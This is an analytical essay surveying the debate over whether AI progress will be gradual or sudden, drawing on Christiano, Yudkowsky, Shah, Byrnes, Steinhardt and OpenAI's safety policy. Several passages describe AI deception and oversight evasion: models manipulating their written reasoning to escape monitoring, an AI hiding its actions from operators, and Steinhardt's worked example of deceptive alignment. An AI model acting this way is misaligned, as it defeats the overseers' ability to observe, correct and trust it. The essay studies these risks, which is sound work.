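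Christiano playfully tried to estimate such a gap when a reader asked about the difference between an ordinary person and the mathematician John von Neumann. He compared it to a 50 percent improvement in speed, based on how much runners' times vary. He then looked at how long the land speed record had taken to rise by that much, and the intervals were shorter than he expected. If information technology improves ten times as fast as industry, an interval of eight years becomes less than ten months. He admitted that the analogy seemed to undermine his point and said he no longer thought it was a very good analogy.

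One reader suggested that researchers might be using the wrong kind of algorithm for a crucial problem, so that a better one would suddenly make typical cases a hundred times faster to solve. Christiano knew of no such advance with a significant economic impact. He said his view would probably change a lot if such advances were common, and that even one would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff.

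### Seeing problems in advance

Gradual progress is Shah's main reason for hope. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gives roughly a 90 percent chance that AI will not cause human extinction by acting against people, even without extra work by those most concerned about the long-term future. If the most powerful AI were instead below human level and, within a week, someone had a system far smarter than any person, he would put the chance of disaster at about 70 percent, though with much less confidence. He therefore regards the shape of takeoff as a crux, meaning that his conclusion depends on it.

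Like Kulveit, Shah expects AI systems to fail in small ways before they fail in catastrophic ones. He thinks nearly any route to extinction would involve an AI deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had noticed an earlier, less harmful case of deception. Researchers would then have to fix the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom and releasing the system again. As evidence that they would, he points to how much fairness research followed the discovery that AI systems could be unfair.

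That example comes from Shah's own field, but it concerns how researchers respond to faults and is not evidence about whether AI will improve gradually. Elsewhere in the interview he used technical knowledge, for example to argue that trained systems behave more like collections of rules of thumb than like machines pursuing one clear goal, but he cited no experiment or trend to support gradual progress. He also said he did not know why other people's intuitions about patching differed from his.

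Shah has kept the main part of this view. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he still expected to see problems coming and thought researchers could already work on the main ones. By then he headed Google DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the range of human abilities. He now put more stress on one exception. When AI systems first become powerful enough to take control, they will be in a situation that none of their predecessors faced, and good behaviour before that point may not carry over.

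By 2025, OpenAI had adopted gradual progress as a principle of its safety policy. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published that year, the company says it used to picture AGI as a single "discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in "a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

Whether developers expect continuous or discontinuous progress affects which decisions they consider safe. If progress is discontinuous, today's systems are mainly useful as practice for later ones, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI gives this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2, an early language model, over concerns about misuse. If progress is continuous, the best way to prepare for the next system is to learn from the current one by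 releasing it and studying how people use it. OpenAI also noted that people in the field had judged the release of ChatGPT in opposite ways, depending on which kind of progress they expected.

This is good evidence of what OpenAI believed, or at least of the policy it wanted to defend, but weaker evidence that the belief is right. OpenAI gives little support for the change beyond the steady growth in its models' usefulness, and it has a commercial interest in a theory that makes releasing products part of safety work. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI complains that OpenAI's message about the pace of development is confusing and asks what "continuous" means. The objection is fair, since a series of increasingly useful systems could still include large jumps.

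Another critic argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that developers will inevitably respond too late to exponential growth if they treat past success as an assurance and wait for visible effects. The critic also worried that OpenAI might remember the GPT-2 decision only as an embarrassment and never work out exactly why it had been a mistake. OpenAI does caution in its statement that lessons from earlier models and training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

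Developers also need to see the faults of the intermediate systems. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the step-by-step reasoning its models write before they answer. According to Pachocki, this method is becoming less reliable, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Developers can therefore gradually lose the means to observe their models' abilities as those abilities grow, which would make Shah's early warnings harder to recognise as they became more important.

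### Will the same process continue?

In all these inferences from experience, past smoothness is evidence about future progress only if the same process produces both. So far, people have done most of the research, tested their ideas on slow experiments, and increased computing power as budgets allowed. An AI that could do the research itself might change that process.

Experience of steady progress is good evidence against frequent, random jumps. If each year carried a 20 percent chance of a jump, the probability of a decade without one would be 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Ten smooth years would therefore make this hypothesis about nine times less likely relative to any that predicted a smooth decade. But the same record can't distinguish between progress that is continuous throughout and progress that is continuous while people do the research and jumps once AI takes it over, because both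 hypotheses predict smooth progress until then. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion are predicting something closer to the second.

Gradualists reply that AI will take over research by degrees, with no single moment at which the process changes. Shah imagined an AI twice as capable as a human, then three times, then four. He thought this could still happen if each system designed the next, because a new design might start out worse than the old one and gradually overtake it. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of a coding assistant that helps OpenAI's programmers finish their software a little faster, and so does perhaps 1 percent of the work of creating the next AI. One reader of Christiano's essay made the same point about chips. By the time an AI can decide to improve the chips it runs on, people will already be using slightly weaker AI to improve them.

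This reply meets the objection on continuity, but the pace can still change enormously. Suppose AI does a share f of the research in almost no time, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes

1/(1 − f)

times as fast as before. At 1 percent the effect is barely noticeable. At 50 percent research goes twice as fast, at 90 percent ten times, and at 99 percent a hundred times. The step from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the speed by as much as everything before it. The formula overstates the gain if researchers also have to wait for experiments or new chips, but it shows how a steadily rising share could produce a very steep curve.

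*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model with the same general shape, in which AI help shortens the early stages slightly and the later ones much more, because by then AI is doing most of the work. Davidson gets his three-year estimate by dividing the extra computing power required, about 3.5 tenfold increases after adjusting for better algorithms, by the rate at which developers add it, 1.3 tenfold increases a year. His aggressive figures, one tenfold increase at two a year, give six months, and his conservative figures, eight at one every two years, give 16 years. Davidson doesn't assume a jump in any of these estimates, so someone could accept the gradualist reply completely and still not know whether developers would have months or more than a decade to learn from the intermediate systems.

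The size of each step also matters, because experience with small steps is a weaker guide to a large one, even when the trend behind them is the same. In one online exchange, a gradualist argued that past tenfold increases in scale had made only a limited difference to general ability, so the next one was extremely unlikely to produce an agent that could take over the world. The other person replied that developers had come close to a hundredfold increase in a single step with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

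Training might also produce a different kind of system while the curves continue as before. Shah illustrated this with a search for a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The search first finds simple rules, such as taking the centre square or blocking an opponent who has two in a row. Eventually it finds a program that works through every possible continuation of the game and never loses. Shah thought that if human-level AI came from current techniques, there was about a 70 percent chance that it would contain a search process like that program's, learned in training. He did not present this as a reason to expect a jump. The score in tic-tac-toe might hardly change, because the simple rules already work fairly well, but the difference could be much greater in a harder domain.

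Shah also expected a jump in the number of tasks on which AI is superhuman. In a newsletter about the interviews, he suggested that most tasks depend on a few underlying abilities, such as the ability to learn from other people's knowledge. When AI got close to human level on those, it would start to beat people at many tasks at about the same time, though the abilities themselves could have improved steadily.

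OpenAI's leaders expect progress to continue but have grown more cautious about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development. Based on internal results, Pachocki strongly expects the present pace to last into that stage. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down to study its systems more carefully as they approach that point. Pachocki goes further, believing that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

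## The view that the training creates a blind spot

The earlier entrants mostly started by considering machines that have taken over the work of improving machines, which researchers have no experience of. They had few capable systems to learn from and doubted that those systems would be a good guide, so they reasoned about feedback, thresholds and the range of possible minds. In their view, a researcher who has watched loss fall for ten years knows the present kind of progress very well, but may be slower than an outsider to see that it could end.

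The training creates a blind spot only if AI progress can break from its trend and the training makes researchers less likely to expect such a break. The earlier entrants argued in detail that a break is possible, but they gave much less evidence about how the training affects researchers.

### Feedback, from Good to Bostrom

Good's 1965 argument used no facts about the computers of the time. He thought that once machines could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky pointed out that many people had since questioned this, and he tried to work out what the conclusion depends on.

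A machine that can design a better successor might still improve only slightly. If the first redesign adds 10 percent of the machine's original ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 percent. If each redesign instead adds 10 percent of the machine's current ability, it will be more than 100 times better after 50 redesigns.

Yudkowsky therefore treated the return on reinvested intelligence as the central unknown. If returns shrink quickly, AI progress is a "fizzle", in which even millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one. If returns are about as good as those human economies already get, AI speeds up growth slowly enough to give people some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. Yudkowsky himself thought that returns are high and come quickly, because an AI could rewrite its software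 or obtain more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the idea into an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people supply the effort, it grows only as fast as they can hire and fund researchers. Once the system supplies most of it, the effort grows with the system's intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence and so cancels out the growing effort. Bostrom thought a takeoff would probably be explosive if it happened at all, though he did not rule out a slow one.

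Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had measured these quantities, and existing AI systems played little part in their reasoning. The equation helps identify what people disagree about, but it can produce almost any growth curve, depending on how recalcitrance behaves. Researchers are still studying a narrower version of the question. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether better software alone could sustain the feedback on a fixed amount of hardware, in which case a shortage of chips would give no protection.

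### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky used a nuclear reactor to explain the idea of a threshold. In a pile of uranium, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. A reaction that starts at a level of 1 reaches k^n after n generations.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff online, one of the claims in dispute was Christiano's, that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a tiny difference in k produces completely different behaviour:

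| Generations | Level when k = 0.999 | Level when k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | about 0.00005 | about 22,000 |

The two values of k differ by only 0.2 percent. Someone adding uranium to the pile would see the change as a small adjustment like the hundreds before it.

But the neutron level changes smoothly in both reactions, and after 100 generations the growing one is only about a fifth larger than the shrinking one. As k passes 1, the reaction switches from shrinking to growing. Whether people experience that change as sudden depends on how long each generation lasts and how far k rises above 1.

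The first self-sustaining artificial chain reaction illustrates this. Enrico Fermi's team started it at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, with k at 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Those 14 doublings would have multiplied the level about 16,000 times. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have taken 1.4 seconds.

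Fermi knew about the delayed neutrons and had calculated which layer of uranium would take the pile past the threshold. Yudkowsky comments that relying on the graph of neutron intensity to continue as before would have been dangerous for students at Chicago. The example illustrates the blind-spot argument because someone watching only the graph has excellent data on how the pile behaves below the threshold and no reason to expect different behavior above it.

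However, the graph did contain a warning. As Fermi's team withdrew a control rod in stages, the neutron level rose and settled at a new value each time. If an outside source supplies s neutrons per generation, that value is

s/(1 − k)

It is 10 times s when k is 0.9, 100 times s at 0.99 and 1,000 times s at 0.999. Anyone who plotted these values would see them climb more and more steeply, and with the right theory could estimate the threshold. The example therefore supports the gradualists' view that there are signs in advance, but also Yudkowsky's view that they are hard to read without a theory. He thought nobody understood intelligence as well as Fermi understood neutrons. He also warned against taking the comparison too far, since a pile of uranium does not try to push the control rod back out.

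### Trends that depend on who does the work

Yudkowsky's most direct argument against extrapolation concerns Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his graph showed computing power following the same trend even after a cheap computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would make the inventions needed to sustain the trend. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, because engineers produce the trend and it should therefore speed up if the engineers become much faster.

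He worked through a deliberately naive version. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then the researchers themselves start running on computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, then 4.5, and so on. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months

after which speed is infinite. Yudkowsky did not believe this as a forecast, because physical limits would intervene and researchers also have to wait for experiments. He did think it showed that the old trend would become a poor guide. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would get through a year of thought in about 31 seconds, and he found it hard to believe that such minds would still need 18 months to design the next chip.

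Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who described it in 1976. Inflation and unemployment had moved in opposite directions while the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank changed its policy, people changed their expectations and the old relationship shifted. A pattern can therefore hold for decades and still depend on conditions that are about to change.

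Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view, predicting a case from the record of similar cases and ignoring its special details. Experiments support this method for familiar tasks. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping better from last year's date than from this year's plan. Hanson also warned that it is far too easy to invent new abstractions about the distant future, and that people should first show that such abstractions are useful for things they can check. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view breaks down when nobody agrees on which cases are similar. Kurzweil compared AI to Moore's law, Hanson to the arrival of farming and industry, and another writer to prophecies of a new world, all of which had failed.

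The Lucas critique applies more to some of the curves that machine-learning researchers study than to others. A chart of benchmark scores by year depends on how fast people work, so it could bend sharply if AI took over the research. A scaling law plots performance against computing power instead of years, so faster researchers might only move along the curve sooner. A new kind of algorithm could replace that curve altogether, but this would require a discovery as well as more speed.

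### Chimpanzees and humans

The earlier entrants also thought that minds could be far more intelligent than humans. Yudkowsky notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and that people play chess with visual systems that evolved for spotting predators. He sees no reason why improving a mind should suddenly become much harder just after it reaches the human level. If it doesn't, AI might pass through the human range quickly, because that range is a small part of what is possible.

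Yudkowsky's evidence that such improvement pays off comes from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brains also grew larger while their design was improving. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, evolution would have favored smaller brains, which use less energy, as the design improved. This is reasonable evidence that returns did not collapse on the way to humans, but much weaker evidence about returns beyond that point, and he describes the comparison of time spans as greatly oversimplified.

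The comparison with chimpanzees is more directly relevant to continuity. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's technology but less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be. He also argued that the prior probability of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case.

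To see why, let p be the probability that this explanation is right, and suppose that if it is, it fully accounts for the human jump even though intelligence normally improves smoothly. The jump can then multiply the odds that intelligence is inherently prone to jumps by at most 1/p. For someone who starts with a 20 percent belief in jumps, the human case can raise that belief to at most 33 percent if p is one half, but to as much as 83 percent if p is one twentieth. With the same evidence, the conclusion depends almost entirely on how plausible Christiano's explanation seemed beforehand. Yudkowsky thought that theories made to excuse the few awkward facts available often do not deserve a high prior.

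He also thought the explanation missed the point. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them separate chimpanzees from humans. Those changes helped people chip hand axes and outwit each other, yet the same brains later proved capable of nuclear engineering. So there must be some small modification to a chimpanzee-like mind that opens up a huge number of new fields at once. Evolution wasn't selecting for ability in those fields, but the result is still evidence of what a small change to a mind can do.

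This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a modification impossible, but it does not show that AI developers will reach it before they have built weaker systems that transform the economy. Yudkowsky conceded that the path should look somewhat different when developers aim at generality, and he found it plausible that AI would become general at an earlier and weaker stage than humans did. But he denied that this guarantees years of enormous but manageable economic change before the most dangerous systems arrive.

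Culture is one possible explanation for how a small change could have had such a large effect. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, about ten people on average will try it before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent, about twenty will, and at 99 percent, about a hundred. The arithmetic is the same as for the reactor below its threshold. A species might therefore gain little from culture until its copying became fairly accurate, and then gain a great deal. Someone on Christiano's side could argue that a developer measuring how well knowledge accumulates would have noticed the improvement from 90 to 95 percent and funded further improvement.

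Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training altogether. He is responding to the argument that evolution created a much faster learning process, the human mind, whose gains soon far exceeded evolution's own, and that training could create something similar inside an AI. Pope answers that human progress sped up when culture let people keep what earlier generations had learned, most of which had previously been lost when each person died. A neural network keeps what it learns throughout its training, so it has no similar loss to overcome. If he is right, the sudden human progress came from removing an obstacle that AI developers do not face.

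### Judging the future by today's tools

These arguments are not about machine-learning researchers, whom Yudkowsky criticizes in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He writes that when the heads of AI laboratories explain why AGI is decades away, they usually say that they do not know how to build it, that even today's results take exhausting work, and that they see every day how stupid current systems are. He suspects that they are estimating how long it would take to build AGI with their present tools.

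Those tools improve quickly. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one computer science graduate can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five. But researchers at the frontier never feel this improvement, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy. Their work will be hard whether AGI is two years away or fifty, so they cannot infer from its difficulty how close AGI is.

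He supports this with two historical cases. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90 percent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One was a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program works out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60 percent, and within months it had risen to about 70.

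The argument about difficulty is persuasive, but the cases are a small and selected sample. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. Some experts on the panel were less confident than they had sounded, but they became suitably cautious as soon as someone asked a precise question, and the Winograd prediction had not yet been proved wrong when he wrote. He did not compare the panelists with mathematicians or philosophers, who might have been equally silent.

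The essay is also hard to use against gradualists because it is about when AGI will arrive, not whether progress will be smooth. Someone who expects AGI too late can still expect a sudden jump, while Amodei expects both smooth progress and an early arrival. He is clearly not judging the future by how hard his tools are to use, so if practical work causes the mistake that Yudkowsky describes, it has not done so in every gradualist.

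### Smoothness as a default

In his September 2021 comments on Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky disputes the assumption of continuity itself, calling the essay a long filibuster on the theme "Smooth outputs are default." As he reads it, Christiano takes the cases that might suggest a jump, finds a reason why each may not apply, and returns to the assumption without having defended it. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine an opposite essay that assumes sudden takeoff and shows that each argument for a slow one could be wrong. He suggests that this essay would be just as easy to write and no more convincing.

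He argues that a small difference in design often makes a large difference in effect. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slightly slower versions of their successful aircraft. Similarly, a small increase in an AI's ability to hide what it is doing from its operators could change its behaviour completely. If it can hide only 95 percent, it has good reason to do nothing suspicious, but if it can hide everything, it may act.

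He also doubts that competition removes such surprises. Before the Wright brothers succeeded, people were spending plenty of money on travelling machines, but very little on the approach that worked. By the same reasoning, companies could invest a trillion dollars in AI while the decisive prototype is in a neglected part of the field. Christiano answered that people competing for something that valuable usually start investing in a promising approach while it is still worse than the alternatives. He accepted that his view would weaken if spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

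The charge that Christiano gave no argument for smoothness is unfair, because he argued from competition, and that argument includes claims about investors that could be false. Yudkowsky has a stronger objection to the step from design to effect, since a rival's nearly finished product may be worth almost nothing. But his examples are also selected. Estimating how common such jumps are would require counting the technologies that improved gradually as well, and neither of them did so in the debate.

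The comments are even weaker as evidence about machine-learning training, because Yudkowsky does not trace the assumption to loss curves. He blames a liking for abstract and reassuring arguments, which he associates with Hanson and the effective altruism movement, and too much faith that investors will already have found anything worth finding. Economists and philosophers have these habits at least as much as engineers do, so if he is right, people could pick up the assumption without ever training a model.

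### A different kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes has a more specific reason to distrust experience with current AI. He has a doctorate in physics and now studies the algorithms of the human brain. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a scenario that many of his colleagues regard as obsolete, in which a small team uses very little computing power to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months.

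Byrnes thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The design for the whole brain has to fit into the fairly small genome, and that same design, unchanged, has produced farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a simple and extremely powerful learning algorithm exists, that it works differently from a language model, and that someone may discover it. Because a brain needs so few resources to run, he guesses that human-level AI of this kind might need only about as much hardware as a good gaming computer.

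If so, the record of language models is of limited use. Byrnes thinks the models get most of their power from imitating human text, which lets them advance quickly to roughly what people already know. Developers then have to gather examples or build practice environments for each new kind of work. He expects the later type of AI to learn a new job as a person does, by trying it and working things out. He complains that researchers, when asked, agree at once that AI methods might change in important ways, but then answer every other question as if no change were coming.

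This is the clearest statement of the blind spot because it identifies both the experience and what the experience leaves out. But it is one researcher's impression of colleagues, and the theory behind it is controversial. Critics point out that several quite different network designs perform about as well as the standard one, which suggests that scale matters more than any single algorithm. They add that the brain may depend on many details besides the cortex. Christiano's point about early investment would also apply if the first version of the new algorithm worked badly.

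In Liron and Byrnes (2025), *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom*, Byrnes expects language models to plateau. They have continued to improve rapidly since the interview, which is evidence against an early plateau, but we can't infer from this whether another kind of algorithm remains to be discovered.

Byrnes's background fits the claim about training only loosely. He came from physics and doubts that present trends will last, but several of the people who established scaling laws for language models were also physicists.

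### What would count against sudden takeoff

Christiano's main complaint in 2021 was that the other side took credit for surprises it had not predicted. Yudkowsky had said that people who accept gradualist arguments are surprised by events such as AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano replied that anyone who wants to claim this has "got to be able to say something in advance". He thought Yudkowsky's views, to the extent they had implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been more wrong than right. Yudkowsky thought events had gone further in his direction than he had expected, which he acknowledged was also a way of being wrong.

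Christiano and Yudkowsky had difficulty agreeing on a bet. Christiano expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, to grow steadily. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it advanced rapidly within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He might have accepted a bet in which Christiano took one particular path and he took "literally anything else". His confident predictions were about what happens after AI crosses the threshold, and he expected world output to stay near its trend until then. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could not win a bet on those predictions until the world was ending.

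A theory that allows for both steady growth and jumps loses support relative to gradualism whenever growth is steady. Suppose, for illustration, that a gradualist gives each of five AI products an 80 percent chance of growing steadily, while someone with no firm expectation gives each 50 percent. If all five grow steadily, the evidence favours the gradualist by 1.6^5, or about 10 to 1. If all five jump, it favours the other person by 2.5^5, or nearly 100 to 1. The theory could instead predict smooth progress right up to the threshold. A smooth record would then not count against it, but AlphaGo and GPT-3 would no longer be evidence for it.

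Yudkowsky saw part of this problem in 2013. He conceded that his model gave only vague qualitative predictions where Hanson's gave numbers, and proposed that each side write down its assumed growth curves precisely enough to check them against history and rule some out. He could still be right without giving dates. The theory of chain reactions was correct in the autumn of 1942, before anyone had seen a pile sustain one. But physicists had already measured how neutrons behave, which gave others a reason to trust that theory, while the theory of intelligence explosions has no comparable measurements behind it.

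Yudkowsky's version of this view leads to one prediction that people could eventually check. In 2013 he expected a self-improving system either to stall without outside help or to grow rapidly, with perhaps only a narrow range in between where progress is slow and steady. In 2021 he suggested that AI would be mediocre at improving itself for about a month, or possibly an hour, before it became great at it. Christiano expected AI to double the speed of the whole field first, and thought it might take another six months to double it again. If AI substantially sped up AI research for several years without causing runaway growth, that would be hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's version. He and Christiano would have to agree beforehand on what counts, because Yudkowsky was already asking whether an AI that helped lay out a chip would qualify.

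## The view that each background supplies part of the evidence

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thinks that most people on both sides trust one kind of evidence too much. He entered machine learning in 2011 and explained his position in an early 2022 blog series, *More Is Different for AI*. He begins with the history of the field, which he argues should make people wary of forecasts that simply extend current trends.

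### The Engineering and Philosophy approaches

Steinhardt describes two ways of thinking about the risks of machine learning. People who take the Engineering approach start from existing or past systems and look for problems that are already serious or seem likely to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach think more about the limiting case of very advanced systems. They are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for any current system, such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclip factories because its only goal is to make paperclips.

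Engineers and philosophers both expect trouble from AI systems whose objectives differ from what people want. Engineers cite cases such as Facebook's recommender system, while philosophers rely on arguments like those in *Superintelligence* and are more confident that the problem could threaten humanity's existence. Both groups also worry about systems facing situations unlike their training data. An engineer might study a self-driving car that fails on unfamiliar roads. A philosopher would probably expect more data to fix the car, and would worry more about situations for which people could not supply data even in principle.

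Steinhardt says that committed engineers tend to find Philosophy confused and ungrounded, and that committed philosophers think most Engineering work has little to do with long-term safety. He puts the median machine-learning researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at about 0 percent. He based this figure on his impression after a decade in the field and did not survey anyone. Sympathy for a way of reasoning is also different from an expectation about takeoff. Christiano's argument from competition, for instance, is largely conceptual but leads to gradualism.

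### Qualitative changes in machine learning's own history

The series takes its name from a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that changes in quantity can produce new kinds of behaviour. In one of Steinhardt's examples, 20,000 cars might need more than an hour to cross a road that 10,000 can cross in 15 minutes. He calls any such change "emergence" and uses "phase transition" only for the sharp ones. Nearly everyone in a small population had to farm or hunt, while people in larger ones could specialise. This division of labour also counts as emergence, but it developed fairly continuously, so evidence of emergence is not automatically evidence against continuity.

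Steinhardt finds four such changes in machine learning:

- **Storage.** A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. Cheap storage made it practical to learn from large collections of data. IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, although the idea dated from 1949.
- **Computing power.** Deep neural networks do worse than simpler methods when data and computing power are scarce, and far better when both are plentiful.
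- **Few-shot learning.** GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in their input, although nobody had explicitly trained them to do so.
- **Grokking.** In a 2021 experiment, networks learned their training examples perfectly within 1,000 steps but still failed on new ones. Their accuracy on new examples shot up only after about 100,000 steps.

Steinhardt dates these changes to about 1995, about 2015, 2020 and 2021, so they are coming closer together. An engineer who extrapolates trends should extrapolate this one too, and expect other trends to break more and more often. Steinhardt therefore calls pure extrapolation "self-defeating" as a way to predict the future.

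The claim of acceleration rests on four cases that he picked himself. He admits that selection and recency probably affect the list, though he offered to bet on further phase transitions. The cases also differ greatly in importance. Cheap storage helped make machine learning a serious approach to AI, while grokking appeared in networks trained on artificial logic and mathematics problems. If people remember only the large changes of the 1990s but notice small ones from last year, changes will seem to be speeding up even if their rate is constant. A gradualist could also accept the first two cases, because both took years. The last two look more like jumps, but they are jumps relative to model size or training steps, and researchers have since tested how sharp such changes are.

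In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) roughly estimated that new abilities take between six months and five years to go from their first signs to being everywhere. That is continuous progress by Kulveit's definition. But institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology, so even a five-year rise could be too fast for them.

Steinhardt also looked at other sciences, to guard against having chosen convenient examples. In the series' *Appendix*, he concludes that emergence is common across the sciences, especially in biology, which he considers the closest to machine learning. He treats this as a prior and says it changed his views about as much as all the machine-learning examples combined. This makes his case less dependent on four events, but it has a similar selection problem. Scientists write far more about cases where an increase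 in quantity produced a qualitative change than about cases where it did not.

### Three anchors for prediction

*Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) recommends that forecasters reason from several "anchors", or classes of things that resemble future AI systems in some useful way. Current machine-learning systems are the obvious first anchor, but they reveal little about abilities that have yet to appear. Humans are the second, since future systems will presumably learn to do many things that people do well and machines do badly. However, the comparison doesn't show when this will happen, and it can lead people to see human traits in machines.

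The third anchor is an ideal optimiser, where the forecaster asks what a system would do if it pursued its objective perfectly. Steinhardt values this anchor because its predictions often contradict those from the other two. But it leaves out most of what researchers know about neural networks, including that their training is "smooth and continuous", and he thinks people who rely on it are therefore too pessimistic. Early thought experiments featured one AI far more powerful than any other technology of its time. Steinhardt instead expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities, a view close to the gradualists'.

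Yet he uses a thought experiment of his own to identify a possible jump. In it, an AI agent comes to do most of its learning from context while it works, instead of during training. Training changes a model slowly, while learning from context is fast, so the agent's behaviour might change suddenly once it learned mostly from context. Seeing this possibility requires some knowledge of how models learn and a willingness to imagine a system nobody has built.

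*ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022) works through a longer example, deceptive alignment. It assumes that a model has a goal of its own, that its trainers reward something else, and that the model can plan ahead. If the model acts on its own goal during training, the trainers' adjustments will gradually remove that goal. The model therefore serves its goal better by behaving as the trainers want until training ends. Suppose that training lasts 100 rounds, that people then use the model for 10,000 rounds, and that the model gains one point for each round in which it acts on its own goal. By behaving well throughout training, it gives up at most 100 points and later gains 10,000.

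When Steinhardt first heard this argument, he found it crazy because it "just wasn't how ML systems worked". On reflection, he thought he had reacted this way because the argument requires a system to plan long-term and understand its training process, and the systems he knew were bad at both. Since those abilities could emerge with scale, he stopped giving his initial reaction much weight.

This is the series' most direct description of how experience with machine learning shaped an expectation. It concerns how AI systems behave, but the same habit of treating a missing ability as permanent could also distort forecasts of how fast they improve. He also kept some objections that came from his experience. For example, he thought a system would probably learn what its trainers want before it could make long plans, because rewards are usually simpler to learn than behaviour. He concluded that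 deceptive alignment was unlikely to happen exactly as described, but that something like it might.

In *Anchor weights for ML*, Steinhardt assigns a weight to each anchor he relies on. Current machine learning gets 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems get 3, thought experiments get 2, and humans get 0.3. He would also accept the reverse ratio between current systems and thought experiments, but he considers 5 to 1 indefensible in either direction and thinks many people favor one over the other at least that heavily. One reader objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, since future systems will resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that specific questions are better, but thought the list would reveal hidden disagreements. The list can do that, but the weights are his own judgements, and he did not derive them from how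 well each anchor had predicted anything.

### How far findings generalise

Steinhardt disagrees most with the philosophers about experiments on present systems, which he thinks can reveal a lot about future ones, even across a phase transition. One case he cites is adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes. Researchers discovered them in 2013. Networks had changed a great deal by 2022, but as far as Steinhardt knew, they all still had the weakness, and the main partial remedy was still the same.

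His second example is data efficiency. From about 2016, researchers found that a network already trained on a large dataset needed fewer examples to learn a new task, and that more and better data reduced the number further. Taken to its extreme, this trend implied that a model would need only a handful of examples, which is what happened.

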